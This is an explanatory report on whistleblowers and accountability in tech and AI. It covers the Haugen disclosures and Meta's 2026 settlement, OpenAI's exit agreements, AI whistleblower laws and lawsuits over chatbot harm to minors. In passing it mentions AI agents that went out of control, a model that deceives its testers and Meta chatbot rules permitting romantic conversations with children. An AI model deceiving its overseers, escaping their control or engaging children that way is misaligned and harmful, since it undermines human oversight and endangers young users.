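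Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. A company spokeswoman pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision meeting with top executives and had said repeatedly that she did not work on the subjects she was discussing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued in a post that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that "it's safer not to look at all". He also called the claim that Meta put profit before safety "just not true". He was confronted with that statement in court five years later.

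Both parties in Congress praised Haugen, but the bills that followed stalled. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it in that Congress. Opponents in both parties feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability. A bill to give outside researchers access to platform data did not reach a floor vote in either chamber. The European Union adopted a law that provides such access in 2022.

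### Five years to a settlement

State attorneys general did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new law. They announced a joint investigation in November 2021 and sued Meta in federal court in October 2023 under consumer protection statutes and the federal law on children's privacy. Newsit's *Η Meta σε δίκη σταθμό* (2026), a Greek news report, traces the suit directly to Haugen. Her documents gave the states' lawyers good reason to demand more documents, but according to EPIC, a US privacy group, the claims relied heavily on research and messages that Meta had to hand over in the litigation.

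Internal research mattered so much because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. To get around it, the plaintiffs attacked design features such as endlessly scrolling feeds and tried to show that Meta knew what those features did. This argument won two jury trials in March 2026. Jurors in New Mexico set a penalty of $375 million, and a day later a Los Angeles jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million from Meta and YouTube. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

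The states' own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Their first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, who had emailed Zuckerberg in 2021 about frequent reports of harmful content. He testified that Zuckerberg's public denial that year was "not an accurate statement", according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta's lawyer said the company had taken the risks to teenagers seriously and had not deceived anyone. Meta settled eight days into the trial, before Zuckerberg had testified.

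The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms of the settlement, which the judge entered as a binding judgment the same day, according to PPC Land. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta may not show them like counts and must offer them a feed that no algorithm has personalised. An independent auditor may take concerns straight to the attorneys general, a right missing from the accord that AI companies signed at the White House a month later.

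Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and nearly a third of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying as much. Even the full amount would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year; The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts that revenue at $201 billion. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the settlement doesn't change Meta's business model, which relies on advertising for nearly all its revenue and sells young people's attention as part of that. Thousands of suits by families and school districts continue. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which predates Haugen's time at the company.

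Haugen said in Democracy Now!'s *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* that she came forward because of her work on ethnic violence, political manipulation and foreign interference. The changes that followed mostly protect American teenagers, because state attorneys general can sue on behalf of consumers in their own states. Haugen had also warned the Senate that Facebook was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia, but attorneys general cannot sue on behalf of people there.

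### What Meta did about research and former staff

A few weeks after the first articles, The New York Times reported that Facebook had made some internal discussion groups on safety and elections private to limit leaks. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents suggesting that the company had gone further. According to The Washington Post, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. It advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would keep their messages out of court, and to avoid words such as "illegal". Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

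If the employees are right, Zuckerberg's warning came true at Meta. But Haugen cannot be the only cause, because court filings from 2025 allege that Meta had already dropped a study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta says the method was flawed. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) describes documents, unsealed in October 2026, that show staff resisted internal proposals to study teenagers' health and set a goal to get academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for declining mental health.

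Meta never sued Haugen, but it took Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy until 2017, to arbitration. Her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), accuses executives of sexual harassment and other misconduct, which Meta denies. The severance agreement she had signed barred her from disparaging the company and required disputes to go to a private arbitrator. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta, without ruling on whether the book's claims were true. Her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, kept selling the book.

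In June 2026, Sarah Wynn-Williams sued in California over the arbitrator's order against promoting her memoir, arguing that it violated her right to free speech and that she had signed under financial pressure. Formosa Deportiva's *La denunciante Sarah Wynn* reports her complaint that Meta's representatives followed her to public events across Britain. At one literary festival she sat on stage and, on legal advice, said nothing. Meta asked the arbitrator for further sanctions anyway, and sales of the book rose by 304.5% in a week. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports Meta's response that she accepted a $780,000 payout and its conditions. A judge ruled against her in September without deciding whether the gag was lawful. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports his finding that she gave up her chance to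 challenge the arbitration in court by taking part in it for more than a year before suing.

### What carries over to AI

Leaked documents are harder to dismiss than a whistleblower's word. Clapper could deny the phone programme under questioning until a newspaper printed the court order. Meta could call Haugen too junior to know, but it could only dispute how people interpreted its own slides. An engineer who leaves an AI company and calls its newest model dangerous will get the same reply Haugen did, and a log of the company's test results would be much stronger evidence. Such logs may be harder to obtain than the documents Haugen leaked, because most of Meta's staff could see those, while AI companies have good reason to let few people see their research on dangerous abilities.

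An insider also needs a law that someone has broken. The ACLU could argue that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records went beyond what Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed. Haugen's lawyers had to present her concerns about teenagers as a complaint that Facebook had misled investors. An AI researcher who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen, or that it deceives the people testing it, may not have found a violation of any law. Unless one of the new AI whistleblower laws applies, she may have to show that the company told investors or customers something false. That approach works best against companies that publish detailed safety promises, and it gives other companies a reason to promise less.

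The lawsuits against Meta also depended on the company's own written research on its users. An AI developer that fears similar lawsuits can run fewer tests on its models or route the results through its lawyers. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but not for never doing a study. Lawmakers can close that gap by requiring developers to run specified safety tests and keep the results.

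## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of AI whistleblowers

Until May 2024, OpenAI got departing staff to agree not to criticise it by threatening to take away pay they had already earned. Sarah Wynn-Williams, by contrast, gave up her right to criticise Meta in return for a severance payment.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments. A researcher who received $2 million of equity vesting evenly over four years and left after three would give up the last $500,000. The other $1.5 million would have vested, and most people would see it as pay she had already earned, like last year's salary.

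OpenAI sent departing employees a release in which they promised not to sue the company. The release also contained a non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote on 17 May 2024 that the agreement banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life, and that even admitting it existed was a breach (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity.

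Secrecy kept the exit agreements in place, because people who had signed couldn't warn colleagues about to leave or applicants weighing an offer. The public could easily mistake their silence for contentment. Journalists could report on the agreements only with the help of someone who had not signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, had refused. He said publicly that he had given up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him (Fortune, 2024). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put the equity's value at nearly $2 million.

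Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in any document and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" because he "did not know this was happening".

Four days later Piper published documents that made this hard to believe. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity, according to Business Insider, and those papers gave the holding company sweeping power over that equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* adds that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, a former head of personnel, had also signed papers with such provisions, and that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed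 the restrictive agreement itself. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew how managers were using the power, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, but it is much harder to believe that nobody in senior management knew.

Vox also reported that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. The company gave some of them seven days, although an earlier contract had promised 60. When one employee objected to the threat against vested equity, OpenAI warned instead about exclusion from future share sales. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its staff can turn equity into cash mainly through sales that the company arranges. A former employee excluded from those sales might hold equity worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell it.

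OpenAI backed down on 23 May, telling former staff in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. This included Kokotajlo. It also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to the statement in Quartz. The exception is defensible because a mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee, but senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one and often know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. In June, OpenAI promised former staff the same access to share sales as current staff.

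No court or regulator had ordered any of this. OpenAI was competing for researchers who could choose their employer, and few would take a job if the company might later withdraw their pay. Non-disparagement clauses are common when a company pays severance. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had used them in some severance agreements and said it was removing them. OpenAI had gone further by tying the clause to vested equity, which employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes described to Vox as "egregious and unusual".

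### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

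The signatories argued that AI companies have information about the dangers of their systems that they have little duty to share with governments and none to share with the public. Employees could disclose it, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it "focus[es] on illegal activity" and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet covered by any law.

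The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms that cover risk-related criticism, and to stop using vested pay to retaliate against critics. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous route for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stay protected. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not punish someone for making confidential information about risks public if no adequate anonymous route existed or if it had failed. In return, they accepted that staff should use such a route first once it existed, and should not release confidential material unnecessarily.

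The letter did not describe a particular dangerous system or decision, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering so few specifics. That is a fair complaint from a reader trying to judge how dangerous the technology is, but the signatories were asking for permission to disclose confidential facts and could hardly include those facts in the request.

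In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. An SEC rule forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays successful informants. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers.

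The SEC rule applied to OpenAI even though its shares are not publicly traded, and the complainants did not have to prove that any model was dangerous. But the rule could not help much with the signatories' main problem, because it does not cover danger itself. To report a danger under the rule, an employee would have to present it as a deception of investors, as Haugen's lawyers did.

### A lawful release that an engineer thinks dangerous

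Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on making a company's models cheaper to run. While testing a new one, she finds that, with some effort, she can get it to explain how to disable the alarms on a common type of hospital equipment. She thinks an attack could kill 20 people. Her managers hear her out, decide that few attackers could use the information, and keep to the release date. They may be right. No law forbids the release, and she wants to tell a government official without losing her job.

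In most of the United States, an employee of a private AI company who reports a danger but no wrongdoing would be taking a risk. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the federal government. Laws for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. New York is an exception, since its law also protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

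California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, so it doesn't cover an engineer who works on cutting running costs.

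The harm she fears is also too small to qualify. The danger must arise from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A colleague on the safety team who believed, with good reason, that the same flaw could kill 200 people would have a much better claim to protection. That colleague could also report a breach of SB 53 itself, whatever the number of victims. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the release would be unlawful if the developer had promised in its framework to hold back a model like this one.

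Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is too strong for the safety team, who know the test results best and now have a right that Kokotajlo lacked, but it reasonably describes what the law offers most other engineers. SB 53 also does not forbid exit agreements that ban public criticism, because it protects only disclosures to officials and inside the company. OpenAI could lawfully bring back much of its old clause, as long as it left those channels open.

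The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect her. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a weakness that might let someone steal the technology, or an "AI violation". An AI violation includes a breach of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to the public. The engineer could report that her managers heard her warning and went ahead. She would be protected even if she turned out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

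Sayidali and colleagues argue that "substantial and specific danger" is a workable standard because federal employees have worked under it for decades, and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before someone may speak. A company could still object that the standard is a matter of opinion and would let any engineer who loses an argument take it to Washington. Koch is not neutral, since he runs a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, but the history supports their argument. The bill protects reports to regulators, Congress and managers but not to the press, which limits the harm a mistaken report can do. It also bars companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, as Meta did with Wynn-Williams. Unlike the SEC's programme, it offers no reward, so an engineer who expects never to work in the industry again would still have to weigh that loss against a right to sue.

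In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the engineer could not yet rely on it.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of law they learn of through their work. It defines a breach broadly, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being strictly unlawful. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports about AI. Because the Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, a release that was lawful in California might be a breach in Europe. The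 European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive even protects someone who goes to the press, if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. Neither American text does that. An engineer at a Paris office could therefore speak to the press in cases where her counterpart in San Francisco would risk dismissal. The Californian could still report concerns about a model sold in Europe to the AI Office, which could question the company, but she would probably have to fight any dismissal under American law.

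### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. In the weeks before, she had objected to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the discrimination allegation.

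The timing is somewhat suspicious, but an executive who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and the company has a duty to act if she does. People outside OpenAI have not seen the complaint or the investigation, so they can't tell which account is right. Whistleblower laws address this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. Under SB 53, a protected employee has to show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The executive would have trouble getting that far, because sexual content is a real danger to children but does not resemble the catastrophes the statute covers. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no employee can prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions. If OpenAI's account is true, the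 lack of an independent hearing hurts the company too.

A similar dispute arose in the autumn, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about AI agents that had gone out of control. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* says that New York City Council members raised the report on 5 October with Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development. Dwyer said that she had played no part in the decision and did not know whether sharing information was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation. She could not tell the council what the researchers had shared and with whom. The council needed to know this because a company may legitimately dismiss people who leak its secrets.

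### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had not been dismissed, and he had nothing to reveal about a particular product. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves.

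Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a rival will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make that decision alone. He had moved to Anthropic only in May because he believed it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he took his concerns to his managers there and considered a safety job before he quit. He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was right.

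Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned about uncontrolled AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in reply that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on track to have one.

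Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee with a private grievance, but it confirmed only what people at Anthropic believe. Coxon released no documents, and training models gave him no special knowledge of whether humanity will survive the decade. He did not need a whistleblower law, because he had already resigned and gave only his opinion. If he had stayed and reported a specific danger, SB 53 probably would not have covered him, because his job was training models, not managing their risks. Hubinger could say publicly that his employer had no plan for the central problem in his field, which no former OpenAI employee who had signed the old exit papers could safely have done.

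Lawmakers reacted within days and in greater numbers than after earlier warnings from AI staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI for details of its runaway agents. Coxon's resignation explains only part of this response. Thune had been working on his legislation since before July, the senators' letters concerned OpenAI's incidents, and the audit law that California's governor signed that week had passed the legislature before the resignation.

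His influence was more direct in New York, where Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, invited him to testify on 5 October. He told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the industry's habit of fixing things after they break suited a photo-sharing app. Dwyer, appearing for OpenAI, would not estimate the worst-case risk and said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable". She also argued that OpenAI should get the technology to as many people as possible so that they could benefit.

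The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. One of her bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports, a reward that Grassley's bill does not include. An informant would receive money only if the company had broken a rule that carries a fine, which the San Francisco engineer's company had not done.

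## Harm to chatbot users: what reporters and bereaved families changed

Bereaved parents are in a stronger position than the engineer in San Francisco, who could not point to any law her company had broken. American law lets parents sue a company for negligence or for selling a defective product, whether or not a legislature has written rules for AI. Since 2024, parents have brought such suits against chatbot makers, and reporters have found out what staff at Meta had approved and what staff at OpenAI had known.

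### What Meta let its chatbots say to children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out for staff and contractors what to accept when building and training Meta's AI products. It barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

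The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. Reuters later showed that senior staff had approved the behaviour in writing, so Meta could no longer blame such conversations on faulty software or on testers who set out to provoke them.

Reuters sent Meta questions before publishing. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. The questions clearly prompted the removal, because Meta made it after Reuters asked and before the article appeared. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which does not explain how they got past the lawyers and the ethicist. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the updated document, so outsiders cannot check the new rules.

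Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day. Senator Edward Markey cited the article in a letter to Meta and pointed out that he had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined more than 40 other attorneys general in a warning that, according to the California Department of Justice, went to 12 leading AI companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not require the companies to change their products.

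Meta made larger changes over the following year. In October 2025 it previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, the invented personalities on its apps. In January 2026, before those controls had launched, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters, according to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* notes that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harm to children. The Reuters report probably started this process, but the trial date or a similar ban at Character.AI could explain the timing equally well.

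Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters only "until the updated experience is ready", so it can restore access whenever it likes. It is unclear whether it had done so by late 2026. Teenagers never lost access to Meta's general assistant. In July the company announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide. In October it added a tool to its Meta AI app that shows parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

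### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. He had been talking to characters on Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented personalities. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Google had employed both founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

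Section 230, which protects companies from liability for what their users post, was a smaller obstacle for Garcia than for the people who sued Meta over Instagram. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it yourself. Garcia's lawyers also focused on the service's design and the company's failure to warn parents.

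Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, since a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. If a court fully accepted that argument, most suits over a chatbot's words would be dismissed early, as suits over the contents of books usually are. In May 2025 the judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let the main claims go ahead.

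Lawyers disagree about whether the judge also found the chatbot to be a product, which matters because product liability law covers products, not services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she did. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, reports that she left the question open. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for those about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the case never reached a jury.

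In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The settlements spared the families a trial, where the public might have seen the company's records. No appeal court reviewed the speech ruling, so other judges do not have to follow it.

Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing press reports and questions from regulators. This is unusually direct evidence that scrutiny caused a change, but Garcia's suit, the judge's ruling and the FTC's order had all come within the previous year, and it is unclear which mattered most. The company could lift the ban unless the settlement prohibits that.

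### Adam Raine's parents and ChatGPT's parental controls

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They made seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). Four concern ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, with each issue raised under both product liability and negligence. The others are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets relatives pursue a claim the dead person could have brought. In September, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired.

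On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). By the end of September it had introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts if a child seems to be in distress. It had also described a system for predicting which users are under 18. OpenAI probably began some of this work before the suit, since five weeks was hardly enough time to devise it all. But ChatGPT had been on the market for almost three years without parental controls, and the suit is the most likely reason OpenAI introduced them that month.

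The company conceded less in court, where it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this defence "disturbing" in a Bloomberg report by Rachel Metz. Parents who bring a case like this can expect the company to examine their child's conduct in public.

Others followed the Raines. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI in San Francisco and halted them until the court assigned a trial judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the original request for coordination, five of which involved deaths. Only two of the people who died were minors, and the oldest was 48. In four cases the plaintiffs rely on the California law that makes it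 a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. A company that breaks a safety law can be presumed negligent, so these plaintiffs may not need to prove that OpenAI was careless. They would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies amounted to deliberate encouragement, which is difficult when no person wrote them.

The parental controls help only families that know about them and have linked their accounts. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They say the company never warned them, although their son had talked to ChatGPT about ending his life three weeks before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested their account.

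### Testing the teenage version

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a safer mode that switches on when a user's stated, verified or predicted age is under 18. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advocates for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. On 7 October it rated the new mode an "unacceptable risk" for minors.

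ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, and reviewers found many of its answers clinically sound. But crisis referrals became less common, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis response. The old version gave a hotline number for 33% of those prompts, and the teenage mode did so for 23%. To test age prediction, the researchers registered accounts as adults and then, over a week, sent 982 prompts with signs that the user was a child, including a stated age of 13. None of the accounts switched to the teenage mode, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

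The researchers also spent up to an hour at a time discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on accounts linked to a parent's, but hardly any alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes the company as saying this made the findings inaccurate. The objection to the alert test is plausible, and OpenAI's records could settle it. It doesn't explain the fall in hotline referrals or the failure to recognise a 13-year-old, neither of which depends on a parent's account.

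Common Sense Media has interests that could bias its verdict on ChatGPT either way. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, which makes a harsh verdict more believable. But Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a California act named after Adam Raine, and measured ChatGPT against its requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2026. It will require crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks from July 2027, so in California OpenAI will not be allowed to withdraw the alerts it introduced after the Raines sued. OpenAI, which had also funded a coalition of child-safety groups, endorsed the act.

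State attorneys general, who had earlier sent letters, had meanwhile begun to sue. In June 2026 a coalition of them asked OpenAI for documents, and Florida became the first state to sue. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety, as the states had argued against Meta, and they call the chatbot a public nuisance. They want fines and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A judge may well find that last demand too far removed from a consumer's complaint about a chatbot.

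OpenAI answered that AI rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", and that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the states' evidence may predate the August launch. The states reply that adding safeguards does not show that the product is now safe, and Common Sense Media's results support them. OpenAI had been working on age prediction since 2025, so the teenage mode did not originate with the suits, though by August the company had good reason to want one as evidence in court.

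### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed six of them at the town's secondary school. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about her for eight months.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account because she had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. A spokesperson said management decided against it because her messages did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account, but she opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the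 attack.

OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, but the public learned of the internal debate from the newspaper. Particle's *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* reports that, according to officials in British Columbia, the company met them the day after the attack and did not mention the flagged account. The Canadian government then demanded safety changes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports that by 26 February OpenAI was saying its recent policy changes would have sent the shooter's messages to the police, and was promising further steps to meet the government's concerns. The company committed to reporting credible threats and working more closely with Canadian police and health agencies. Altman apologised to the town in April, and the province's premier,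 David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

If OpenAI had already rewritten its policy, the report cannot have caused that part of the change. The report is a much better explanation for the company's further promises, which came days after ministers demanded them. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI has kept those promises, because they see neither the flagged chats nor the decisions about them.

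### The case against telling the police

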